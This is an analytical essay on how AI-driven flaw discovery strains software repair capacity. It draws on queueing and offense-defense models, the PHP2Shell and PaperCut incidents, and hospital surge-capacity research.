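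If people rediscover a share p of flaws each year at a steady rate, the chance of rediscovery during a wait of w weeks is:

1 − (1 − p)^(w/52)

The table applies this to a ten-week wait and to the earlier example of a ten-week surge, in which 200 flaws arrived each week.

| Rediscovery rate per year | Chance during a ten-week wait | Rediscoveries before repair, capacity 100 a week | Rediscoveries before repair, capacity 120 a week |
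|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | 1% | 62 | 17 |
| 20% | 4% | 230 | 62 |
| 50% | 12% | 700 | 190 |

The number of rediscoveries is almost proportional to the flaw-weeks of exposure, so a fifth more repair capacity prevents nearly three-quarters of rediscoveries, whatever the rediscovery rate. The rate matters even more than the capacity. A team with the larger capacity and a 50% rate has three times as many rediscoveries as a team with the smaller capacity and a 5.7% rate.

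The second person to find a flaw may be another researcher who reports it, so not every rediscovery helps an attacker. But attackers don't report what they find, so their discoveries are missing from bug records.

There is no good estimate of the rate for 2026, but there are some striking cases. One involves PHP, a programming language that runs about 70% of websites. Two serious flaws had been in PHP for more than a decade, according to Whittaker's *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over* (2026). On 11 August 2026, a researcher at the security firm Calif reported the mistake behind one of them. OpenAI independently reported the same mistake that day, and another firm, Wiz, reported further ways to attack it 13 days later, according to The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026).

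The timing was only partly chance, because Calif was auditing PHP under Patch the Planet, an OpenAI programme, so both were examining the same code in the same weeks. Still, a flaw that had gone unnoticed for a decade was found quickly once several capable teams examined the code, which attackers can also do.

Project Glasswing offers a rough count of flaws that were discovered twice. Garrity found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. In September, Anthropic's ledger had 2,736 entries, 202 of them marked as fixed. The 18 are 0.7% of the entries, or 9% of the fixed ones if they all belong to that group. Neither figure is an annual rate, because the flaws had waited for different lengths of time. The 0.7% is probably too low, because most of the other flaws had no patch that could reveal a second discovery. The 9% leaves out the flaws that nobody had fixed.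 Some of the 18 may not be second discoveries, because a developer could have removed the flaw while rewriting the code for another reason.

Flaws found by AI may not be rediscovered at a steady yearly rate. If only the strongest models can find a flaw, the risk of rediscovery may be very low until attackers get a comparable model, and then rise sharply. A patch that takes ten weeks but arrives before then could be safer than one that takes three weeks but arrives afterward.

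### Finding a flaw first and repairing it in time

To keep a flaw out of attackers' hands, defenders have to find it first and then patch it before attackers find it too. Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, model this as a race in which each side has a steady chance of finding the flaw. Let A be the average time attackers need to find it, D the average time defenders need, and R the average time from the defenders' discovery to the patch. In their model, the chance that defenders win is:

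A/(A + D) × A/(A + R)

If attackers and defenders each need a year on average to find a flaw and repair takes ten weeks, defenders find the flaw first half the time and finish the patch before attackers find it in 84% of those cases, for an overall chance of 42%. Cutting the repair time to one week raises this only to 49%. Even instant repair couldn't raise it above 50%, because attackers find the other half of the flaws first. Halving the time defenders need to find a flaw, with repair still taking ten weeks, would raise it to 56%.

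When the repair queue is long, faster repair helps more than faster searching. If repair takes a year, defenders have a 25% chance of finding and repairing a flaw before attackers find it. Halving the defenders' search time raises that chance to 33%, while cutting repair back to ten weeks raises it to 42%. During a surge, faster searching also lengthens the repair queue, which removes some of the benefit of searching faster.

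The formula covers only independent discovery before a patch exists. Leaks would lower the defenders' chances, and attackers can still study the patch after its release.

### What time-to-exploit measures

Time-to-exploit is the number of days from a patch's release to the first known attack, so it is negative when the attack came first. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, reports that the average fell from 63 days in 2018 to −1 in 2024 and about −7 in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. In *M-Trends 2026*, Kutscher (2026) concludes that attackers now routinely exploit flaws before a patch exists.

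This doesn't mean that attackers use a typical flaw a week before its patch. They never use most flaws at all, and the average leaves those out. It also combines zero-days with flaws that attackers first used after the patch. Suppose attackers exploit ten flaws, three of them 70 days before the patch and seven of them 20 days after. The average is:

(3 × −70 + 7 × 20)/10 = −7 days

The average is the same as Mandiant's, but an organisation that installs every patch within two weeks would avoid attacks on seven of the ten flaws. If every organisation did this and attackers stopped using those seven, the average would fall to −70 days, which would look ten times worse even though attackers were using fewer flaws.

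Faster installation can't stop the first attacks on the other three. Oracle's E-Business Suite, which companies use to run their finances and other operations, had a flaw like this in 2025. Mandiant found successful attacks from as early as August, and the attackers sent extortion emails in September. Oracle couldn't have repaired the flaw in August if it didn't know about it then.

Patching quickly still helps after a zero-day attack, because other attackers usually follow the first. The three flaws that Mandiant saw attackers use most in 2025 were all zero-days. At least two groups exploited one of them, in Microsoft's SharePoint Server, before the patch, and three more did afterwards. Several suspected Chinese espionage groups likewise began using a flaw in SAP's NetWeaver business software after SAP patched it. Time-to-exploit is based only on the first attack, so it doesn't reflect the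 later attacks that a patch could have prevented.

Zero-days had not become much more common by the end of 2025. Google Threat Intelligence Group tracked 90 flaws disclosed that year that attackers had used as zero-days, up from 78 in 2024 but down from 100 in 2023 (Paganini 2026, *Google GTIG*). These counts include only detected attacks. The 2025 total was about one in 535 of the CVEs published that year.

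Exploitation almost doubled in 2026 by the count in the September study from Google Threat Intelligence Group. The group concluded that AI was measurably changing the pace of exploitation as well as discovery. The count doesn't show how many attacks faster patching could have prevented. Estimating that would require knowing how many attacks came after a patch was released, and how long after.

Exploits were the way in for only 32% of the intrusions that Mandiant investigated in 2025 and could trace to a starting point. In the rest, attackers used methods that patching does little to stop, such as deceptive phone calls or access that another group had already gained.

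### PHP2Shell

The two PHP flaws, known as PHP2Shell, went through all four states. They let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2024 | A PHP developer notices the first signs of one flaw |
| 11 August 2026 | Calif and OpenAI report that attackers could use it to take over a server |
| 25 September | Developers propose a repair |
| 17 October | Amazon records an attempted attack |
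| 18 October | Developers finish the repair |
| 20 October | Word leaks |
| 21 October | PHP releases the patches, a day early |
| 25 October | An attacker compromises 25 servers |
| 26 October | CISA adds both flaws to the KEV list |

The longest delay came before anyone knew how serious the problem was. In 2024 the PHP security team considered several repairs, but each risked breaking existing software, slowing it down or forcing other developers to change their code. The team decided by consensus and couldn't agree. Few people understood that part of PHP well enough to help, and nobody knew of a practical way to attack it, so other work came first. The PHP Foundation calls the delay "a structural failure". More staff would have helped, and so would a way to settle the disagreement. The team is now moving towards majority decisions.

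After the August reports, the repair took another ten weeks, even though it was the top priority for the Foundation's security staff. Developers took 45 days to propose a repair, 23 more to finish it and 3 to release it. The repair changed 390 files, according to *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team* (Daubois, 2026). Because the repair itself was hard, a team with no backlog would still have needed much of those ten weeks.

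Someone other than the defenders seems to have known about the flaws before the patch. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) and Arghire's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (2026) both report that Amazon recorded an attempted attack on 17 October. Whittaker thinks the attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws themselves. Nobody has established which, so we can't tell from this case how much of the danger came from rediscovery.

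A leak becomes more likely the longer a flaw goes unrepaired and the more people know about it. Suppose 100 people know about a flaw, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of leaking it in any week. Over ten weeks, the chance of a leak is 63%, compared with 18% if only 20 people know. These odds are invented, but they suggest that a leak can be a greater danger than rediscovery when many people know about a flaw.

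The PHP project had good reason to tell many people, since it wanted the largest web hosts to have the patch before attackers could study it. The flaws stayed secret until 20 October, when an anonymous post, a screenshot of Calif's attack tool and a video that Calif had published by mistake spread within hours, and a security company publicly confirmed that the flaws were real. Early the next day, Chainguard published software containing the repair before the agreed time. Attackers could then study the repair while most users were still waiting for it, as the Foundation complained (Greig, 2026, *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*). Chainguard's chief executive replied that reports of attacks justified the early release. ericlbarnes (2026) argues in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* that those reports don't hold up.

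The flaws were public without a patch for about 23 hours. PHP's developers could respond that fast only because the repair was already complete. If the flaws had leaked on 20 September, the repair would have been four weeks from completion, and every site using PHP would have had to stay exposed or go offline.

Even 23 hours caused a good deal of disruption. Greig reports that companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline, and Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*, reports that banks in Japan did the same. InfoQ describes operators spending the release day working out whether they ran PHP and where to get the patch. Much of the advice was also wrong. Daubois writes that the most common recommendation, switching off a particular setting, protected against only one of the two flaws.

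The mass break-ins that many people feared had not happened by 26 October. Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts by 22 October, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials had not seen any succeed. CrowdSec's *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (2026), a security company's record of attacks on its customers, lists 1,187 internet addresses that had tried the flaws by 25 October. Half of them sent only one request, although a real attack needs several. CrowdSec attributes this to the lack of a public exploit that worked reliably on an ordinary PHP installation. Attackers did break into several decoy servers that a researcher had set up, according to Alspach's *5 Latest Updates On PHP2Shell Exploitation* (2026).

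A more serious attack came to light two days later. By 25 October, a suspected Chinese group had taken over 25 servers in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea, three of them in a network linked to the US government, according to The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026). The group had built its own exploit for one manufacturer's firewalls, apparently with help from AI tools.

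The owner of a firewall that contains PHP usually has to wait for the manufacturer to test the repair and issue an update. On 26 October, five days after PHP released its patches, Cisco and Oracle were still publishing lists of their affected products, so some owners may still have had no update to install.

The speed at which most organisations patched therefore had little to do with PHP avoiding the worst outcome. The flaws were hard to exploit, and the largest hosts had received the patch in advance, though nobody can say how much each factor helped. Many servers remain exposed. An analysis that Greig cites identified 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, at least 758,000 of them on versions that the PHP project no longer supports. Unless another supplier repairs those versions, their flaws will remain public and unpatched for as long as anyone runs them. Cisco Talos estimated that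 about half of all vulnerable PHP systems may never receive a patch.

### PaperCut

In a campaign reported in September, attackers used hundreds of AI agents to exploit two flaws in PaperCut, a program for managing printers. They broke into at least 440 servers at 395 organisations in 48 countries, some in under 30 seconds, according to *AI agents exploited PaperCut flaws to breach 395 organizations* (Markovic, 2026). *AI-Orchestrated PaperCut Attack Compromises 440 Servers Across 48 Countries* (Ticong, 2026) reports that nearly half of the servers had links to education.

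The agents developed, tested and ran the exploits. Cosandal and colleagues cite a report that the agents' first successful break-in took less than four hours, presumably from when they started work. At 30 seconds each, 440 consecutive break-ins would also take less than four hours. The need for skilled labour used to limit how many organisations an attacker could reach while a flaw stayed open, and this campaign suggests that AI is removing much of that limit.

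Accounts differ on whether patching could have prevented the break-ins. Ahmed (2026), in *Hackers Use Hundreds of AI Agents to Exploit PaperCut Zero-Days*, calls the flaws zero-days, while Cosandal and colleagues call them recently disclosed. Both may be right if attackers began using the flaws before a patch was released and continued afterward.

Without a patch, the most useful precaution would have been to keep the servers off the public internet. If a patch existed, organisations would have needed to install it within hours to be sure of avoiding attack. Few can do that, since patching even ordinary office computers often takes a week or more. Cutting a typical delay from 30 days to 15 would have helped only organisations that the attackers had not reached by day 15.

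PHP runs on millions of servers, but the largest confirmed PHP2Shell attack compromised 25. Attackers compromised at least 440 servers running PaperCut, which is far less widely used. The number of unpatched machines was a poor guide to the damage in both cases. Whether attackers had a reliable exploit mattered more, and defenders can't assume that attackers will take long to get one.

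## What happens when AI speeds up both attack and defence

A long repair queue looks much more dangerous if attackers can get working exploits within hours. The think tank IAPS warns in *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* that faster discovery could create systemic risk if repair can't keep pace. CSIS, another think tank, predicts in *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* that attackers will outrun defenders who keep working at human speed. But AI could speed up repair too, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* leaves open which side will benefit more.

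To conclude that repair capacity decides who gains, one has to accept four premises:

1. Flaws arrive faster than defenders can repair them.
2. Attackers can use flaws that are waiting for repair.
3. Attackers strike before the wait is over.
4. AI raises repair capacity more slowly than it raises discovery.

If defenders can repair flaws as fast as they are found, there is no lasting queue of repairs. The queue does little harm if attackers can't use the waiting flaws, or don't get to them before defenders fix them. If AI speeds up repair as much as discovery, the queue is only temporary.

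### Objections to the premises

The richest software companies may have enough capacity to repair the flaws AI finds. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared 13 large US organisations that had early access to Mythos Preview with 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic bars from its models. After Mythos Preview launched, the organisations with early access more than doubled their disclosures relative to the Chinese firms, and they fixed reported flaws as quickly as before.

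This is the strongest evidence yet against the idea that AI discoveries overwhelm repair. But it covers only published flaws, most of which already have a patch, so it would miss a growing backlog of unpatched ones. Such a backlog may well exist. Mosk notes that Anthropic's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws within a month and had not yet disclosed most of them.

The extra work also spread to other vendors. Outside researchers, who earn money by reporting flaws, had no access to the model and had to compete with it. Mosk estimates that researchers who had worked only on the 13 organisations' code submitted 57% fewer reports on that code and found roughly 2.5 times as many flaws as before in other companies' software. Microsoft may keep up with repairs to its own software while a smaller vendor falls behind, partly because researchers have switched to the smaller vendor's code.

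A flaw awaiting repair is also only one step towards a successful attack. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) uses a mathematical model to argue that small increases in the number or quality of defences can offset exponential growth in attacks. If an attacker has to get through several layers of defence and each stops nine attempts in ten, adding one more layer cancels out a tenfold increase in attempts. This works only if the layers fail independently, and the paper points out that an exposed web service may have few such layers.

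Faghani tested one such defence, segmentation, which weakens the connections between systems so that an intruder can't move easily from one to the next. He simulated a network built around a few heavily connected hubs, in which AI finds flaws eight times as fast as people. He concludes that segmentation can reduce the spread of an attack more than faster repair does, but his results table suggests the opposite. His risk index is 0.66 when repair capacity doubles, 0.83 when segmentation cuts the strength of connections by 60%, and 0.62 with both.

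Attackers may also ignore a flaw the whole time it awaits repair. Before the launch, they exploited 1.4% of the 13 organisations' flaws within a month of disclosure. Mosk estimates that this share then fell by about two-thirds relative to the Chinese firms, but the number of exploited flaws did not change relative to other large firms outside China. If a company publishes three times as many flaws and the same number are exploited, the share falls by two-thirds. Attackers evidently left most of the extra flaws alone, at least for the first few months. Repairing those flaws prevented few attacks if attackers would never have found them, but most of the benefit is still to come if attackers would have found them later.

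How fast attackers have to be depends on the length of the wait. In Faghani's model, a flaw is dangerous only from the day a reliable exploit exists until the day of the repair:

dangerous period = repair time − time to get an exploit, or zero if that would be negative

If a flaw takes 40 days to repair and 50 days to exploit, defenders fix it before attackers can use it. If AI makes exploit writing five times as fast, attackers have an exploit after 10 days and can use it for the remaining 30. If repair also becomes five times as fast, it takes 8 days, and defenders again finish first. Faster attackers are therefore a serious threat mainly to defenders who haven't sped up too.

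The most disputed of the four points is whether defenders can speed up as much as attackers. In a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, one AI system found 77% of the flaws planted by the organisers and patched 61%, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). It patched about four flaws for every five it found, which suggests that AI can write repairs almost as readily as it finds flaws. But the competition didn't require anyone to install the patches on working systems.

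Keeping real systems running makes defence harder. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) cites an experiment in which AI agents attacked and defended systems in 23 simulated contests. The defending agents patched 54.3% of the flaws, while the attacking agents gained initial access in 28.3% of cases. But the difference was no longer statistically significant when defenders also had to keep their systems available and prevent every intrusion, as most organisations must.

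Researchers disagree about whether AI will help attackers or defenders more. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) predicts that AI will eventually strengthen defence, but more slowly than it strengthens attack. *AI in Cyber Conflict*, an essay published by the Irregular Warfare Initiative, argues that defence has more to gain from automation because AI makes attacks more efficient but not more effective. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) collected nine arguments that AI favours attackers and nine that it favours defenders. Mathematical models can't settle which arguments are right, but they show which rates matter and how much.

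### A race for each flaw

Yun and colleagues model open flaws as a queue. A flaw leaves the queue when a defender repairs it or an attacker exploits it, whichever happens first. Defenders repair a fixed number of flaws per unit of time, but attackers exploit more of them when more are open.

Their example starts with 5 new flaws per unit of time and enough capacity to repair 2.5. In the long run, as many flaws must leave the queue as enter it:

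arrivals = repairs + exploited flaws

Attackers therefore exploit about 2.5 flaws per unit of time. In the example, each open flaw has a 0.025 chance of being exploited per unit of time, so the backlog settles at about 100 open flaws.

At the start, 5 flaws arrive, defenders repair 2.5 and attackers exploit the other 2.5. If AI makes everything four times as fast, 20 flaws arrive, defenders repair 10 and attackers exploit 10. If only arrivals and attacks speed up, defenders still repair 2.5 and attackers exploit 17.5, seven times as many as at the start. Yun and colleagues report fewer exploited flaws in the three cases (2.06, 8.24 and 13.23), but their figures don't add up. In the first case, 2.5 repairs and 2.06 exploited flaws account for only 4.56 of the 5 arrivals. Their figures still support the same conclusion, that attackers gain most when defenders don't speed up.

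Yun and colleagues suggest that matching the attackers' acceleration may not be enough to reduce the frequency of attacks. In their model, attackers still exploit half of all flaws when both sides speed up equally, but they exploit four times as many per unit of time, only because four times as many arrive. If AI is finding old flaws sooner and not creating new ones, the increase will end when the old flaws run out. Attackers would exploit 500 of 1,000 old flaws with or without the speed-up, but over 50 units of time instead of 200.

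Attackers' speed has little effect on how many flaws they exploit in this model. If each open flaw were half as likely to be exploited in any period, the backlog would double to 200 and attackers would still exploit 2.5 flaws per unit of time. Only repairs reduce the rate of exploitation, and each additional repair prevents exactly one exploitation.

The model gets this result by assuming that attackers eventually exploit every flaw that defenders don't repair. Attackers actually exploit only a small percentage, and many of the rest disappear when people retire or rewrite the software. Including this third outcome changes the results. Suppose that before AI, an unrepaired flaw is 49 times as likely to disappear unnoticed as to be exploited, and that AI doesn't make people retire or rewrite software any faster.

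| | Exploited, original model | Share of all flaws | Exploited, with flaws that disappear | Share of all flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 2.5 | 50% | 0.05 | 1% |
| Arrivals, repairs and attacks four times as fast | 10 | 50% | 0.75 | 4% |
| Arrivals and attacks four times as fast | 17.5 | 88% | 1.3 | 7% |

Speeding up attack and defence equally now nearly quadruples the share of flaws that attackers exploit, because they reach flaws that used to disappear before anyone attacked them. Halving the number of unrepaired flaws still halves the number exploited, but slowing attackers down now helps almost as much.

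Both versions of the example assume that defenders are badly overloaded. Yun and colleagues also consider defenders who receive 100 flaws per unit of time. A defender who can repair 100 in that time loses 6.79 to attackers, while one who can repair 200 loses only 0.29. Recalculating from their assumptions gives lower losses, about 2.5 and 0.1, in nearly the same proportion. As in the earlier queueing examples, capacity beyond the arrival rate is very valuable because flaws then hardly wait for repair.

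### When attackers attract more attackers

The race model covers a flaw only until somebody exploits it. But real attackers can keep using a flaw until the software's owner patches it, and others may join them. Cosandal and colleagues therefore count the attacks on each flaw from when a programmer introduces it until it is repaired.

Three rates matter most:

- g, the growth rate of the group of attackers working on an open flaw
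- d, the rate at which defenders discover a flaw that exists
- s, spare repair capacity, or capacity minus the rate at which new flaws arrive

Each active attacker attracts others and leaves after one attack, so the growth rate g is the rate of attraction minus the rate of leaving. If g is positive, the expected number of attackers on a flaw of age t grows roughly as e^(gt).

Meanwhile, the chance that the flaw is still open falls. The chance that defenders haven't discovered it after time t is e^(−dt). Once they have, it joins an M/M/1 repair queue, and the chance that it is still there after a further time t is e^(−st). The slower of these two declines dominates for old flaws. Multiplying the number of attackers by the chance that the flaw is still open gives the expected rate of attacks at a great age, which is roughly proportional to:

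e^((g − d)t) or e^((g − s)t), whichever is larger

The total number of attacks over all ages is finite only if both expressions shrink with time, so attacker growth must be below both the discovery rate and spare repair capacity.

In the baseline case, attacker growth (g) is 0.15, discovery (d) is 0.25 and spare repair capacity (s) is 0.20, so both conditions hold and the average flaw suffers 34 attacks. Cosandal and colleagues then double the abilities of both sides, so that attackers attract others twice as fast and defenders discover and repair flaws twice as fast. Repair capacity goes from 1 to 2 while new flaws still arrive at 0.8, so spare capacity rises sixfold, to 1.20. Discovery only doubles, to 0.50. Attacker growth rises to 0.55, and because this exceeds the discovery rate, the expected number of attacks becomes infinite.

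This result counts against the claim. Repair has become far faster than it needs to be, and even instant repair would leave the total infinite, because attackers multiply around flaws that defenders haven't found. The formula in the paper also makes it possible to try other combinations:

| Change from the baseline | g | d | s | Expected attacks per flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 34 |
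| Repair capacity doubles | 0.15 | 0.25 | 1.20 | 5 |
| Discovery doubles | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 16 |
| Attack, discovery and repair all double | 0.55 | 0.50 | 1.20 | infinite |
| Attack and repair double, discovery triples | 0.55 | 0.75 | 1.20 | 3 |
| All double, and attackers also finish twice as fast | 0.30 | 0.50 | 1.20 | 7 |

At the baseline, extra repair capacity helps much more than extra discovery. Once attackers and repair have both sped up, discovery becomes the limit, and a modest further improvement in discovery reduces the total from infinity to 3. Cosandal and colleagues prove that when the sum of discovery rate and repair capacity is fixed, the best split makes d equal to s. At the baseline, that split puts 82% of the sum into repair, because repair has to keep up with the steady arrival of new flaws before it has any capacity to spare.

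The last row of the table shows how much the infinite result depends on one assumption. Cosandal and colleagues assume that AI doubles the rate at which attackers attract others, but hold the speed of each attack fixed to isolate the effects of the other rates. Attackers therefore arrive twice as fast but leave no faster, so they accumulate. If AI also helped them finish twice as fast, which seems at least as likely, each flaw would suffer about 7 attacks, compared with 34 before either side had AI. If every rate doubled, including the arrival of new flaws, the total would still be 34, because the same events would happen in half the time.

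The model also leaves out the surge of old flaws that faster discovery would uncover, so it is a better guide to the years after a surge than to the surge itself. It describes a steady state, in which flaws reach the repair queue exactly as fast as programmers create them, so faster discovery has no downside. In reality, faster discovery would also send years of old flaws to the queue together. While that lasted, spare capacity would be negative, and the repair condition would fail before the discovery condition mattered.

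### What the infinite total means

The average number of attacks per flaw in the model is infinite, even though each flaw receives a finite number, because a few flaws stay open for a very long time while the number of attackers keeps multiplying. After both sides double, the share of flaws still undiscovered falls by 39% per unit of time, but the number of attackers on each of them grows by about 73%. The remaining flaws therefore add slightly more attacks in each period than in the one before, without end.

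These old flaws are extremely rare. About one flaw in 13,000 would still be open after 20 units of time, and it would have about 87,000 active attackers. Over each flaw's first 20 units of time, the average is about 13 attacks per flaw at the baseline and 20 after both sides double. Over the first 50 units, the averages are 29 and 138. Attackers still gain from the doubling, but over any realistic period the gain is finite, and it is quite small at first.

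Cosandal and colleagues also model attackers who lose interest. Each attacker still attracts others, but at a rate that fades from the day the first attacker finds the flaw. Eventually attackers leave faster than new ones arrive, until none remain, even if nobody repairs the flaw. If a is the initial rate of attraction and β is the rate at which it fades, the expected number of attacks on a flaw can't exceed e^(a/β).

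With one pair of values from the paper, a = 0.5 and β = 0.1, this limit is about 148. If AI doubled a and interest faded at the same rate, the limit would be about 22,000. Faster attackers could therefore do enormous damage, but the total is finite for any combination of rates. Fading interest is probably the more realistic assumption for a single flaw, because attackers run out of vulnerable machines they haven't already broken into.

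### Offence, defence and the missing queue

Earlier theory asked a broader question, which is whether more investment by both sides favours the attacker or the defender. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, answered it for the discovery of flaws with a simple formula. Suppose a program has N flaws, attackers find A of them at random and defenders find D. The number that only the attackers have found is, on average:

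A × (N − D)/N

If a program has 100 flaws and attackers and defenders each find 10, the defenders will have found about one of the attackers' 10, leaving 9 that only the attackers know. That number rises to 25 if each side finds 50, falls back to 9 if each finds 90, and reaches zero if each finds all 100. More searching by both sides therefore favours attackers at first and defenders later. Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in a model of armies defending a border, where a small defensive force leaves gaps and a large one fills them.

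They suggested in 2019 that better automated tools for finding flaws could follow this path. However, their formula treats a flaw as harmless as soon as a defender finds it, so there is no repair queue. It is easy to add one. Suppose that defenders can repair only 30 flaws in the period, however many they find:

| Flaws each side finds, out of 100 | Usable by attackers, if defenders repair everything they find | Usable by attackers, if defenders can repair 30 |
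|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 9 |
| 30 | 21 | 21 |
| 50 | 25 | 35 |
| 90 | 9 | 63 |
| 100 | 0 | 70 |

When repair is limited, the later stage that favours defenders never arrives, and more searching by both sides keeps helping attackers. This is the best theoretical support for the claim, because it shows that finding every flaw first does little for a defender who can't fix them. The disadvantage is temporary if programmers add no new flaws, since a defender who repairs 30 in each period will have repaired all 100 by the fourth. The formula can't show this recovery because it covers only one period. Repair capacity therefore mainly affects how long the attackers' advantage lasts.

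Garfinkel and Dafoe also concluded that defenders would benefit if both sides tended to find the same flaws. This might happen when both use similar AI tools. In the extreme case, both sides find the same 50 flaws, and attackers have none to themselves. But if defenders can repair only 30, attackers can still use the other 20. If both sides find all 100 and defenders still repair only 30, the overlap no longer helps defenders, and attackers can use 70.

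Analyses still commonly leave out the queue of flaws awaiting repair. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026), a game-theoretic paper, assumes that defenders repair every reported flaw before the next round of attacks. That assumption may suit a company that can update its own servers within hours, but it doesn't suit organisations whose security lags behind the leaders'. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) examines offence and defence for these organisations and contrasts them with large technology companies, some of which employ researchers just to find and patch zero-days. The leaders could reach the stage that favours defenders while the others remain in the stage that favours attackers.

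### Instant exploits and instant patches

Lohn and Jackson (2022), in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, included the delays that Garfinkel and Dafoe left out. They fitted separate equations to historical data on how long people took to write exploits, write patches and install them. According to these equations, when a flaw becomes public before a patch exists, the share of systems that are unpatched while attackers have an exploit rises to 41% after 55 days, then falls slowly to 8.5% after a year.

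The policy report *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields?* (2022) considers what would happen if AI could write both exploits and patches instantly. It estimates that 30% more systems would be exposed on day 100 than without the technology. Attackers would save the weeks they used to spend writing exploits, but defenders would gain little because most of their delay came after the patch was ready. In the historical data, it took about 100 days for half of the machines to install a typical patch.

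In the same model, if exploit writing stayed as slow as before, defenders would gain more from installing patches faster than from writing them faster. Instant patch writing would reduce exposure on day 100 by about 20%. The equations imply that installing patches five times as fast would leave roughly a quarter as many systems exposed, though the report gives this reduction as 400%, which is impossible taken literally.

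The delays in this model stay the same however many flaws arrive, so it has no queue either. Attackers gain when both sides write code faster by the same factor, even if nobody is overloaded, and a surge of flaws would lengthen the delays further. The data also predate current AI systems, and the result applies best to servers and network equipment that owners still update by hand.

Lohn and Jackson also distinguish between tools that search faster and tools that can keep finding new kinds of flaw. A simple automated tool soon runs out of flaws that it can detect, so running it faster lets developers fix nearly all of them before release. A group of human researchers keeps finding more. By the paper's equation, a typical group that finds about 97 flaws in a program's first year will find another 55 in the second. Lohn and Jackson worried that machines that could also keep finding new flaws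 would do more harm than good, because they would keep giving attackers more flaws to use and defenders more to repair. Current AI systems have found flaws that people missed for decades, so they look much more like the human groups than the simple tools.

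## Adding capacity and slowing the inflow during a surge

Defenders who are falling behind can add repair capacity, protect their systems without patches, or ask for reports to arrive more slowly. Hospitals make similar choices when an earthquake or epidemic brings in far more patients than usual, and researchers have measured some of the results.

### Surge capacity in hospitals

A hospital's surge capacity is its ability to care for many more patients than usual. *Evaluating Efficacy of a COVID-19 Alternative Care Site Preparedness Assessment Tool* lists four components: staff, supplies, space and systems (the arrangements that coordinate the other three). In software repair, the staff are the people who check reports, write patches and install them. AI tools and computing power are supplies. Space corresponds roughly to test machines and scheduled maintenance outages. Systems would include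 the rules on who may approve an emergency change.

Adding one resource helps little if another runs out. *The high volume of patients admitted during the SARS-CoV-2 pandemic* describes a hospital that added beds quickly but still couldn't keep up with COVID-19 admissions, and the risk of death rose with the number of patients. The researchers suspected problems with staff preparedness, oxygen and equipment. Similarly, a company that hires developers but keeps one maintenance outage a month could end up with finished patches waiting to be installed.

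*Critical Resources for Hospital Surge Capacity* reports that Hick and colleagues divided surge responses into three levels in 2009. The hospital column below follows the definitions in *Rethinking preparedness planning in disaster emergency care*, and the last column applies them to software.

| Level | In a hospital | In software repair |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | Usual staff, space and supplies | The usual team, tests and maintenance schedule |
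| Contingency | Unusual resources, with little effect on care | Contractors and extra maintenance outages, with full testing |
| Crisis | Care below the usual standard, but the best available | Untested emergency patches, services switched off, minor flaws left open |

The National Vulnerability Database moved to something like the crisis level in April, when it stopped trying to assess every flaw. *Surge Capacity and Capability* advises hospitals to have their procedures ready before a surge. A software team that plans ahead can decide calmly which standards to relax first, when it might otherwise skip whichever test is holding up the next release.

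### What overload does to the work

Queueing models usually assume that people work at the same speed however long the queue is. *The Impact of Work Load on Service Time and Patient Safety* (Kc and Terwiesch, 2009) tested this assumption at a large US teaching hospital, using records of about 3,000 heart and chest surgery patients and more than 17,000 trips by porters moving patients.

Hospital porters and surgical units both sped up under load. Porters took about half a minute off a trip that averaged 13 minutes when load rose by 20%. Surgical patients' stays fell by about two days, or roughly 20%, when load rose by 10%. Some of that reduction came from sending patients home early, which was associated with slightly higher mortality. Porters can't save time by ending a trip early, so their results are a useful check on whether staff actually work faster under load.

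The faster pace didn't last. A week at 1% above the average load lengthened surgical stays by almost six hours, or 2%. If that effect grows in proportion, a week at 10% above average would lengthen them by 20% and cancel the gain. A 10% increase in overwork was also associated with a 2% higher risk of death. Maintainers can probably get through a two-week surge by working harder, but this one has lasted about eight months.

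*Past the Point of Speeding Up*, which used two years of records from 203 California hospitals, found a similar limit. As hospitals filled, patients' stays first grew longer, then shortened as staff discharged patients early to make room. When hospitals filled further, staff could no longer compensate and stays lengthened again. The study estimated that bringing in flexible staff at busy times could have saved those hospitals up to $138 million over 23 months.

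Overload can therefore reduce capacity just when a team needs more of it, and it can also reduce quality suddenly. In *Stress on the Ward*, Kuntz, Mennicken and Scholtes (2013) examined 82,280 patients with one of six dangerous conditions in 83 German hospitals. They estimated that occupancy had no visible effect on deaths in the first week until a department was 92.5% full, above which mortality rose.

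About 17% of the patients were exposed to occupancy above the tipping point, and the study attributes one in seven of their deaths to this crowding, or 78 of the 4,247 deaths in the whole sample. Busy doctors tend to discharge healthier patients early. The statistical model had to account for this because the sicker group left behind could make crowding look deadlier than it is.

Kuntz and colleagues attribute the threshold to the gradual loss of buffers. A department starts with some empty beds. As these fill, managers call in temporary staff and cancel planned operations, and doctors and nurses work harder. When these buffers are exhausted, staff begin to cut corners and make more mistakes because of stress.

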